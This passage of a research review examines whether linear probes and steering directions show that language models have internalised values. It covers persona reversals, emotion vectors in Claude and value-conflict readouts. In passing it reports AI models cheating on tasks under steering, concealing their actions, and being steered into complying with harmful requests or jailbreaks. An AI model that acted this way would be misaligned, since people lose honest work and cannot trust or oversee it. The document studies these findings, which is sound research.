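For the second test, the researchers changed the model's persona. Their evil persona, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics and added a response that fulfilled each request. They took the readout at the end of each response and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one in each pair.

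| Gemma, average harmful score minus harmless score | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe ranked harmful tasks below harmless ones for the Assistant and above them for the evil persona. The encoder, which processed the same conversations, ranked harmful tasks lower for both personas. With a control persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, the probe still ranked harmful tasks lower, but by a smaller margin, so a persona prompt alone doesn't cause the reversal.

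This is good evidence against a fixed "harmful request" detector, but it is less decisive than the change of sign suggests. The encoder's difference shrank by 69 percent, so the text alone can account for a large shift. The encoder also reversed its ranking of true and false statements when a prompt called for lies, so a reversal needn't come from an evaluation. The clean reversal on harmful tasks appeared only in Gemma, and only after a completed response. The difference shrank towards zero without crossing it at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. Because a completed response can fit the evil persona well or badly, the probe may partly be reading that fit.

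Smaller changes to the prompt gave more consistent results across the two models. Prompts such as "you adore cheese" changed how often the models chose tasks about cheese, and the change in the readout correlated with the change in choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 in a harder version, where the prompt praised cheese and disparaged mathematics, or the reverse, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The researchers also changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the persona an interest or an aversion. Of 50 tasks, the one that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in readout in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. They argue that a descriptive probe would miss such an edit, although a text encoder that related the sentence to the task might detect it.

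Gilg and colleagues also measured full sets of utilities for six personas. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant prefers, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The Assistant's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's, while the probe's predictions have a correlation of +0.24. The probe also predicted the other five personas' utilities better than the Assistant's utilities did.

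The evil result is fragile, though. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variance, and in the earlier post a probe from the neighbouring layer scored −0.16 on the same character. The two versions used different tokens and task samples, and neither version explains why the sign changed. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", while the current one says only that some preference information transfers.

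### Steering a choice from 1 percent to 99 percent

For the third test, the researchers steered Gemma at layer 23 by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task in the prompt and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. The added vector's length was 6 percent of the average activation's length. The model chose the first task about 99 percent of the time, and about 1 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the signs. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions of the same length had no effect, and steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

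The researchers chose the layer using 50 pairs and measured the effect on 150 others. However, 38 of the 150 pairs included a task from the first 50, and the researchers set the 6 percent limit after seeing the results. Neither problem could plausibly create an effect this large.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the push keeps activations within their natural range. Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates, so the component along a random direction is typically about 1/√5,376, or 1.4 percent, of an activation's length. A push of 6 percent is more than four times that. If activations normally vary little along the preference direction, the push may move them well outside their natural range. An interchange between real tasks would avoid this problem.

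The earlier post had reported a much weaker effect and described its causal evidence as weak.

| | Earlier post | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the probe | 31 | 23 |
| Push, as a share of activation length | 3% | 6% |
| Task pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs balanced for harm |
| Effect on choice | A shift of about 17 points | From about 1% to 99% |

The layer is probably the main reason for the difference. When Gilg and colleagues later steered at 20 layers, the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26, peaked at layer 23, and collapsed above layer 35. The larger push must also have contributed. The effect of the choice of pairs is less clear. Borderline choices should be easier to change, but the post counted a pair as borderline if the model always picked whichever task came first, and steering would have to overcome that bias. Nobody has varied these factors one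 at a time.

### Where Gemma makes the choice

Steering worked best at layer 23, but the readout generalised best at layer 32. The researchers suggest that the model evaluates each task over that task's tokens and then gathers the result at the end-of-turn token.

They tested this with an interchange intervention. They ran the same two tasks in the opposite order, saved the activation at the end-of-turn token, and inserted it into the original run. If that activation encodes the choice, the model should switch tasks. Inserting it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, switched more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect again from layer 35. The utilities remained readable well past layer 35, although the model had evidently stopped using the information at that token by then.

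The researchers also swapped the activation at all layers at once. When both runs used the same tasks, about 84 percent of choices switched. Renaming the options from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered this to 75 percent, so the token wasn't just storing a letter. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31 percent. The token therefore seems to hold both the preferred task and its position in the prompt. But these swaps replaced the whole activation, so they don't show that the probe's direction carried the choice.

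### Sufficient in Gemma, but not necessary

Removing the direction gave a very different result from adding it. When the researchers ablated it from every token, 98 to 99 percent of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Surprisingly, ablating random directions changed more choices, with 75 to 96 percent staying the same. Gilg and colleagues' simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can do without this one. Ablating the random directions may also have had a larger effect because it removed more of the activation. A control that removed the same amount would test this.

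Other directions carry similar information. The researchers repeatedly removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe, as in amnesic probing, and each new probe did almost as well on familiar kinds of task. Only the original direction generalised to unfamiliar topics, but the second direction predicted the utilities of various personas nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The researchers therefore claim that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one.

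The causal result has not carried over to Qwen. Qwen's probe was more accurate than the one used to steer Gemma, but steering with it moved choices by at most 6 points at any of the six layers tested, compared with 94 points in Gemma at a similar strength. Steering much more strongly had little additional effect. This may be because Qwen uses a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the model's components, which could weaken steering along a single direction.

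This null result is limited evidence, because the pilot used only ten pairs of tasks and may have missed the right layers. In Gemma, steering worked between about 27 and 42 percent of the way through the network. In Qwen, the pilot tested layers at 25 percent, 50 percent and beyond, but none in that range.

The probe also failed on a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic. The correlation was −0.10 between the Assistant's probe and the sadist's utilities, and 0.05 between the sadist's probe and the Assistant's utilities. A probe that works across prompted personas may therefore still fail when training has changed the model's preferences. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, since in Llama-3.1-8B a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the benchmark for all 11 fine-tuned characters.

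### Preference or compliance?

The persona results could also arise because the direction represents compliance with the prompt rather than preference. A persona prompt specifies what the model should like, so under the evil prompt, the model complies by choosing a harmful task.

Gilg and colleagues' main evidence that the direction doesn't simply increase compliance comes from steering the evil persona on pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. The persona chose whichever task they had steered, including harmless ones it was supposed to detest. A direction that only increased compliance should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task wherever it was added. Steering still worked, though slightly less well, when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message.

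This rules out a general compliance switch, but not a label on each task that means roughly "this is what I am supposed to do", because adding such a label to a harmless task would also make the evil persona choose it. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence leaves open some explanations based on instruction-following or on how prominent a task is in context.

Other results count against the narrower version. The researchers trained the probe without any persona prompt, and it still predicted choices between ordinary tasks that no instruction favoured. In the experiments on cheese and mathematics, the prompt gave the model conflicting considerations without saying how to weigh them, and the probe's readout tracked how the model resolved the conflict. A defender of the compliance reading could reply that the Assistant learned in training what it is supposed to do, so it doesn't need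 a prompt.

In the full study, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business scenarios and steered on a single passage. When they pushed a harmless passage in the negative direction, in 49 percent of trials the model raised ethical problems that weren't there, compared with 2 percent when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with a commenter's suggestion on the earlier post that the direction might mean "likely to appear in the answer", because a negative push should then have made the model say less about the passage. The result looks more like a negative evaluation, though the experiment had only nine scenarios.

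The direction may also represent more than preference. It separated true from false statements that the models had answered correctly. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed. Gilg and colleagues treat this as evidence that the preference direction generalises.

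Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found the main direction along which Qwen2.5-14B's activations varied as it supported or opposed 175 value statements. Readouts along this direction correlated at 0.995 with readouts along a truth direction for simple alphabetical facts. Steering along the value direction changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". They conclude that one axis represents both what is good and what the model assents to. If Gemma's preference direction is similar, it may instead represent a general "yes" to whatever is under consideration, and choosing a task would be one example.

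Researchers could distinguish some of these interpretations by asking the model which of two tasks it would rather skip. If the direction represents preference, steering a task along it should make the model name that task less often. If it represents "the answer to this question", the model should name that task more often.

### Does the preference affect anything besides the choice?

A model could consistently choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models, using only their behaviour. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and the utilities predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition.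 They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). Urging the models to make an effort produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time, so they could do better work when told to.

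These were preferences between outcomes in the world, whereas Gilg and colleagues studied which tasks a model would rather do, so the results don't conflict. But they do show that a preference may reliably predict choices without detectably affecting effort. In Gemma, steering along the direction did affect behaviour outside pairwise choices. For example, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, though this doesn't show that the model's ordinary preferences affect compliance.

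### Emotion directions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for emotions and then tested whether they were linked to preferences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who experiences that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

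They then asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The readout for "blissful" on an activity's tokens correlated with its score at 0.71, and the readout for "hostile" at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" on half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, while "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50 to 77 percent.

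The researchers steered with 35 emotions. The better an emotion's readout predicted preferences, the more steering with that emotion changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. This correlation is impressive because the directions came from stories, so training on choices can't explain it. However, the steering was very strong, at half the average activation length across several layers, compared with 6 percent at one layer in Gemma. Also, Claude only stated which activity it would prefer, whereas Gemma went on to complete the task.

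The link between preference and pleasant emotion weakened on a broader set of tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, reports preferences over 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real usage. In four Claude models, preference correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, and at −0.14 to 0.22 with valence, how pleasant it is. "Alarmed" and "enraged" were among the emotions most associated with preferred tasks. Many of those tasks were difficult or urgent, so the readouts may reflect engagement more than liking.

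Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion directions may be proxies for the model's representation of its situation, such as having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction for "desperate" would partly overlap with one for "no way forward", and steering with the "desperate" direction would work to the extent of that overlap. As evidence, Peiris cites the finding that steering towards desperation made Claude cheat more on tasks without sounding desperate. This isn't conclusive, since a state could affect decisions without affecting tone. Peiris also proposes a direct test, which is to apply the emotion readouts to episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes uses sparse autoencoder features but not emotion readouts. If the emotion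 readouts stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, something outside the emotion directions would have to explain the behaviour.

The emotion readouts mostly follow the current passage. At the end of a user's message they reflect the user's apparent emotion, and just before the reply they reflect the tone Claude is about to take. Across prompts designed to make the two differ, the readouts at these two positions had a correlation of 0.11. The readout just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87.

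Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that persists in Claude's activations, although the model can use attention to retrieve emotion representations from earlier in the context. Gemma's preference readout also depends on context, since a single sentence in the prompt can change it for the same task.

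## When would a probe justify saying that a model has internalised a value?

An internalised value is a lasting evaluative disposition, held in a model's weights, that guides its choices across contexts without anyone asking for it in the prompt. Gemma's preference direction meets part of this description, because steering with it changes which task the model chooses. But a direction can affect a choice without being part of a lasting disposition, and a probe can detect a value that the model doesn't act on.

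### Four parts of the claim

A model might know what privacy is, recognise that leaking a medical record threatens it, and hand over the record anyway. Or it might protect the record only because it was instructed to in the system prompt. The claim that a model has internalised a value such as privacy therefore has at least four parts, and each needs its own test.

| Part | Test | What a correlation can show |
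|---|---|---|
| **Concept.** The model represents the value as something distinct from other values. | Train a probe on texts about the value, then try it on new texts, including texts about related values. | That the information is there, which is most of what this part needs. |
| **Application.** The model applies the concept to cases that don't name it. | Try the same probe on descriptions of events, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. | That the value is readable in the cases, but not that the model uses it to judge them. |
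| **Motivation.** The value moves the model's choices. | Swap or ablate what the probe reads, and check that choices change as the value predicts. | Very little, because a by-product can predict choices equally well. |
| **Persistence.** The model keeps the value when nobody asks for it in the prompt. | Repeat the motivation test in fresh conversations, under pressure, and on the model as it was before training. | That readout and choices both stay steady, but not that one causes the other. |

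The first two parts don't show what the model itself values. Someone who despises patriotism needs the concept as much as a patriot does, and can recognise a patriotic speech just as quickly. In Harding's terms, a probe for the concept tests Information and an intervention on choices tests Use. Harding's criteria don't cover persistence, because they apply to one task at a time.

Everything a model does without instructions depends on its weights, so we can test the claim that a value is "held in the weights" only by comparing the model with a version from before the training that supposedly gave it the value.

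### Recognising a value in abstract and concrete texts

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested something close to the first three parts separately. They studied ten values, including equality, patriotism and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they trained linear probes on short explanations of sentences, some about the value and some unrelated to it. GPT-4o scored every word in these explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and the probes were trained to predict the scores.

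They then applied the probes to new explanations, to stories about events, and to written reasoning behind decisions. One story about curiosity described children deciphering a diary they had found in an attic, without using the word "curiosity". For all three kinds of text, the probe for a value gave higher readouts on texts about that value than on texts about the others. Three other language models, which saw only the text, rated the stories much as the probes did. This is good evidence that the probes detect the intended values, but it also shows that other models can largely match the probes' readouts using only the text.

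Steering gave a less uniform result. Adding a value's direction made the models more likely to judge an event relevant to the value and to choose the option that expressed it. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. For the abstract explanations, though, the average probability of the answer "relevant" stayed near 50 percent at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors that steering can't shift.

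The researchers also describe a less interesting explanation, which seems more likely. The models were already nearly certain that some of the abstract texts were relevant and that others were irrelevant, which is why the average was 50 percent. For the events, the researchers had removed the cases where a model was nearly certain. Suppose a push adds 1 to the log-odds of "relevant". It raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but a probability of 99.5 percent only to 99.8 percent. The push could therefore have changed the log-odds equally for both kinds of text, but visibly changed the probabilities only for the events. Comparing changes in log-odds, or finding abstract texts that the models were unsure about, would settle whether this explanation is right.

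Only the steered decisions in this experiment provide evidence about motivation. They show that steering the models towards a value is enough to change a choice, but not that the models' ordinary choices depend on the direction.

### Values with and without an instruction

A persistent value must operate without instructions, so it matters whether a model expresses instructed and uninstructed values in the same way. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call a value "prompted" if a system prompt tells the model to prioritise it and "intrinsic" if the model expresses it without such a prompt. They collected answers to about 26,000 real user queries under both conditions and sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. For each condition, they computed a vector as the difference between the two groups' average activations.

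The two vectors for each value partly overlapped. To see what each contributed alone, the researchers subtracted from each vector its component along the other and steered with the remainder. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-7B's value scores rose, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Steering vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
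| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, minus its overlap with prompted | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, minus its overlap with intrinsic | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector kept 73 percent of its effect on the questionnaire, and the intrinsic vector kept 27 percent. In free-form answers, each kept about half. Part of what the prompted vector adds may therefore be specific to questionnaires.

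Another part seems to be obedience. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, so it can't be specific to any one of them. When Han and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average of these differences, the success rate of prompts designed to extract harmful answers rose from 13.3 to 97.2 percent on one benchmark. A value probe trained on examples produced by value prompts could easily end up detecting whether the model is following the system prompt.

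Training on uninstructed answers avoids that problem, but the answers that expressed a value may have come from a different mix of queries than those that didn't, so the intrinsic vector may partly encode the topics that invite the value. Consistent with this, some neurons specific to the intrinsic vector for achievement responded to mentions of personal projects and setbacks. In this study, "intrinsic" means only that the model expressed the value once without an instruction, not that the value is lasting.

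### A readable variable that didn't govern risky choices

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a variable that should affect a model's choices if models resemble people. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold, than after one they have settled. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B scenarios with open or settled outcomes and asked it for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

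A direction fitted to 756 matched pairs separated open from settled outcomes at layer 18, including in new prompts written by a different model. A rise of one standard deviation in the readout went with a wager 84 francs higher, but this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the type of scenario, the amounts and the source of the prompt. Within matched pairs, changes in the readout correlated at 0.072 with changes in the wager and at 0.001 with changes in the risk level. The original association had come from differences between prompts. The same could happen with any value probe that researchers check against choices in a mixed set of scenarios.

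Steering towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs and left the median unchanged. Steering away from "settled" also raised the average, by 12 francs, so it made no difference which way the model was steered.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open while they steered it. Strong steering raised the share labelled "settled" only from 14 to 20 percent, and the labels were about as accurate as guessing. Since steering barely changed the model's judgement of what the direction was supposed to represent, we shouldn't expect it to change a wager that depends on that judgement. The models in the study's behavioural tests also didn't reproduce the human pattern, so there was no established effect for the variable to explain. The within-pair correlations are better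 evidence because they involve no steering.

### Saying and doing

Researchers often ask a model about its values in a questionnaire, and a probe that matched the answers would be more useful if it also showed how the model acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this for risk-taking in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built steering directions in nine ways and applied each at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it played a game. In one game, the player turns over cards for points until a losing card appears. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst.

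The researchers compared every effect with the effects of random directions, and counted it only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. The counts below are of combinations of method, model and test.

| Source of the direction | Moved behaviour | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0 of 40, together with the row below | 0.7 | 6.6 |
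| Broad personality profiles | (as above) | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 on a risk questionnaire, 6.9 on a personality one |

Directions built from descriptions changed the models' self-descriptions but not their behaviour, while directions built from choices did roughly the reverse. Instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed twelve directions for such shortcuts, the instructions kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 percent for the directions built from choices.

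The directions for saying and doing were also nearly perpendicular, and removing the overlap between them hardly weakened either. Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model report more risk while taking less, or the opposite, by adding a direction of one kind and subtracting one of the other. This worked in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model.

So steering can meet the motivation test for a questionnaire and fail it for the behaviour that the questionnaire is about. It's also not clear that the directions built from choices represent an attitude to risk. They kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other. This fits a habit of choosing larger numbers of cards better than a general disposition, which should have carried over. But the study doesn't show that the models lack a disposition that affects both questionnaire answers and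 choices, because none of the nine methods searched for a single direction that changes both. Removing directions from the model's activations throughout the network also reduced the effect much more than removing them from the steering vector, which suggests that questionnaire answers and choices share some later processing.

### Two directions that steer equally well

If steering towards a value works, it's natural to suppose that the direction represents the value. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, found that this doesn't follow. They relied on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite. With 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so for two values k steps apart the theory predicts:

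similarity = cos(18° × k)

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers extracted a direction for every value with seven methods and measured how well the similarities between directions followed the predicted ranking. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the four methods that use differences between activations had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51. The three that optimise a vector to produce the desired answers had correlations of 0.03 to 0.12, none significant, while the raw activations had a correlation of 0.22. Both groups of methods were about equally good at steering the model towards the chosen value.

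The two groups differed in how they affected other values. Steering towards one value with the first group tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. With the second group, the side effects had little to do with the theory. This is a useful test for a value probe because a direction that raises benevolence should also affect power and achievement in predictable ways, while a shortcut need not.

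A good score on this test is still mainly evidence about the model's concepts, because a model can learn from human writing that benevolence conflicts with power without caring about either. The best correlation also fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had been trained to shape its behaviour. If the geometry measured how firmly a model holds its values, we would not expect that training to weaken the correlation.

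### A readout for conflicts between values

The most direct test of motivation is a case where two values conflict and the model has to sacrifice one. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests of this kind, such as one for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. In the simplest version of their method, each value i has a single number, λᵢ, and all values share one direction, a. The readout for a conflict between values i and j is then:

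readout = (λᵢ − λⱼ)(a·h)

The difference in brackets depends only on which values conflict, and a·h depends only on the current activation. Researchers can use the formula to build a readout for honesty against privacy from conflicts that pair each of the two with another value. Across five models, readouts built this way predicted how the model resolved conflicts that were not in the readouts' training data, with average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.81.

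A second result bears on persistence. This time the researchers trained readouts on examples of the target conflict, in conversations whose system prompt stated which value should come first. They then applied the readouts to requests with no such rule. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for a text classifier. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the composed directions also moved the trade-off the intended way for all eight pairs tested. The average swing was 42.8 points on a judge's scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

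This combination of prediction, transfer and steering comes closer to the full claim than the other studies do, but it isn't yet enough to accept that claim. The shared direction mostly contrasts helpfulness and autonomy with protective values such as privacy and honesty, and it worked less well for conflicts between two protective values. It may therefore represent something like "go along with the user or hold back", although removing a refusal direction left most of its predictive power intact. Also, nobody has compared these readouts before and after the training that gave the models their priorities, or argued with the models to see whether the priorities last.

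### A training run in which behaviour changes first

Suppose we fine-tune a model for 1,000 steps on conversations in which the better answer protects someone's privacy. At each checkpoint, we give it new choices between protecting private information and exposing it. A probe trained before fine-tuning estimates how favourably the model evaluates each option. We define the value readout as the protective option's score minus the exposing option's. At about step 200, the share of protective choices jumps from 30 to 85 percent, but the value readout stays near 0 until about step 600 and then rises to 2.

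On the internalisation reading, the model first learned to give protective answers by some shallower route, then formed an evaluation of privacy that took over its choices around step 600. The same curves have at least three other explanations:

- **Surface policy.** The model learned to pick whichever option mentions consent, and it still does. The readout rose later because further training made privacy cases easier to recognise, but the choices don't depend on it.
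- **Output-tracking.** The readout registers the protective answers that the model was already giving. At first the model settled on an answer only at the last token. By step 600 it was doing so while reading the options, which is where the probe takes its reading.
- **Slow probe.** The model evaluated privacy and acted on the evaluation from step 200. Training had rotated the direction away from our frozen probe, which detected the evaluation only when it became much stronger.

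Three experiments can separate these. One uses choices where privacy and the surface cue point to different options. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) developed this design for examples given in a prompt. It showed models a user's past choices, in which a value such as avoiding harm always coincided with a superficial feature such as formal language, and then asked them to predict the user's choice when the two favoured different options. On average across nine models, only 30 percent of predictions had the user following the value. That result concerns predictions about a user, not values learned in training. To apply the design to trained values, we would offer the model one option that protects privacy without mentioning consent and another that exposes private information but mentions consent.

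Another experiment is to reverse the question and ask which option the model would reject. The question must come before the options, because activations can't depend on later text. If it came afterwards, even a readout that tracks the output couldn't change.

The last is an interchange intervention on the component that the probe reads.

| Explanations to separate | Experiment | Result if the first is right | Result if the second is right |
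|---|---|---|---|
| Internalisation or surface policy | Split cases at step 800 | Choices follow privacy | Choices follow the mention of consent |
| Internalisation or output-tracking | Reversed question at step 800 | Readout still favours the protective option | Readout favours the exposing option, which the model is about to name |
| Internalisation or slow probe | Swap with a retrained probe at step 400 | No effect yet, though the swap works at step 800 | Choices already change |
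| Surface policy or output-tracking | Reversed question at step 800 | Readout keeps its sign | Readout changes sign |
| Surface policy or slow probe | Split cases at step 400 | Choices follow the mention of consent | Choices follow privacy |
| Output-tracking or slow probe | Reversed question with a retrained probe at step 400 | Readout changes sign | Readout keeps its sign |

Some of these explanations can be true together. A model could easily have both a surface policy and output-tracking, since the first concerns its choices and the second concerns the readout. In that case, the fourth row shows only what the readout follows. The split cases rule out only the cue we thought of. If the model relied on another cue, its choices could still appear to follow privacy, and we would need further splits.

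We would need to train a second model to rule out a fourth explanation, that our privacy readout rises because the model represents protective answers as the ones that succeed. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. Training on preferred and rejected answers could raise the readout along this direction for any behaviour it rewarded, even the use of a particular word, and the model then acted more confidently after the behaviour. To test whether our privacy readout works the same way, we could reward a second copy of the model for using an arbitrary word. If the privacy readout came to favour options containing that word as strongly as it favours privacy in the first copy, it would be measuring success in training rather than privacy.

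### A training run in which the readout changes first

Suppose instead that the readout rises at step 200 and the choices change at step 600. On the internalisation reading, the model formed an evaluation of privacy early and only later began to act on it. Versions of the rival explanations also fit this order, although it looks more favourable to the internalisation claim because a cause should come before its effect.

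On the surface-policy account, the early readout marks privacy cases without affecting anything, and at step 600 the model separately learns to favour mentioning consent. On the output-tracking account, the readout follows a growing inclination towards the protective answer, which becomes the most likely answer only at step 600. In this case, our measure of behaviour may also be slow to detect the change. The evaluation could have been influencing the model since step 200, while a strong bias towards giving users what they ask for hid its effect on the model's choices.

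Three experiments separate all six pairs. Any two columns that differ in some row are explanations which that experiment can tell apart.

| Experiment | Internalisation | Surface policy | Output-tracking | Slow behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the protective answer at step 400 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Already rising | Already rising |
| Readout under the reversed question at step 400 | Keeps its sign | Keeps its sign | Changes sign | Keeps its sign |
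| Swapping what the probe reads at step 800 | Choices change | Choices stay the same | Choices change | Choices change |

Swapping alone would not be enough, because swapping a variable for the coming answer would also change that answer. To measure the probabilities, we could borrow a design from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which compares a probe's readout for a motive with the rating the model expresses. It takes both from the same token and uses the model's probabilities for every possible rating instead of the single rating it prints. It then rescales both so that texts stating the motive average 1 and texts stating its opposite average 0. A high readout with a low rating would suggest that the model represents something it isn't expressing.

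If the slow behavioural measure were the explanation, the value would still be real and we would only be wrong about when it formed. The same is true of the slow probe in the first run. If the explanation were a surface policy or output-tracking, we would be wrong about whether there is a value at all. We can't distinguish these errors using the timing of the two curves, or using the lags measured in real training runs.

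### Is a stable, causal direction enough?

Suppose a direction reads how favourably the model evaluates an option, gives steady results across similar prompts, and changes the model's choice when activations are swapped along it. Some would say that this is enough for the model to have the value.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two leading theories of desire. On the dispositional theory, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. On the representational theory, it means having an internal representation of the thing with the right power to cause action. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also approach the question through internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A probe and an intervention together could provide evidence about both the representations and the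 dispositions.

Defenders of this view can also point out that we don't hold people to a higher standard. Someone can value honesty and still flatter a colleague, and we credit people with values without checking where those values came from. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the point to simulated characters run by a language model. One character, whose written description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, spent the day inviting the others and asking what they would like to do. If that goal counts as a desire, a desire doesn't have to originate in the model's weights.

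The opposing view is that a model can have a value without having internalised it, and experiments on belief show why the distinction matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. They taught each fact in two ways, with a persuasive system prompt and by fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents. With either method, the model used most of the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then told the model to examine its beliefs from first principles, or had a second model argue against them. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned one usually defended it, unless the fact was as absurd as a new law of gravity. Tests that didn't challenge the model would have missed this difference, and they could miss it for values too. Resistance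 to argument is an imperfect measure, though, because a rigid habit would resist just as well as a value.

An internalised value must also be coherent. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B weighs sooner rewards against later ones. A probe could read the preference with 99.2 percent accuracy at layer 26, and steering shifted it in both directions, working best at layers 19 to 22. Without a deadline, the preference stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options. But when they set a deadline that only the earlier reward could meet, the model still chose the later one about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared in the prompt. The preference looks stable and causal by the first group's standard, but it failed to guide the model when there was a deadline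 to meet.

Even if a direction causally affects a model's choices, the disposition it reveals may be more like a compulsion than a value. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person disposed to turn on every radio that is off, without seeing anything good in doing so. Some philosophers distinguish such a compulsion from being attracted to something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might require the disposition to come from reasoning towards a goal. To test for this in a model, researchers would check whether the direction changes the model's plans, such as which information it looks up first, as well as which option it names at the end.

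The first group may well be right about what it takes to have a desire, but an internalised value is by definition lasting and held in the weights, so we have to test persistence and origin however strong the causal evidence is. Coherence is better treated as a matter of degree, because people would fail a strict standard too. A probe would justify the claim about privacy if swapping what it reads changed the model's choices in fresh conversations whose instructions didn't mention privacy, if this still worked on split cases and after someone had argued against the value, and if the equivalent swap had no effect on the model from before the training.

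## Does a probe need to read a causal variable to be useful?

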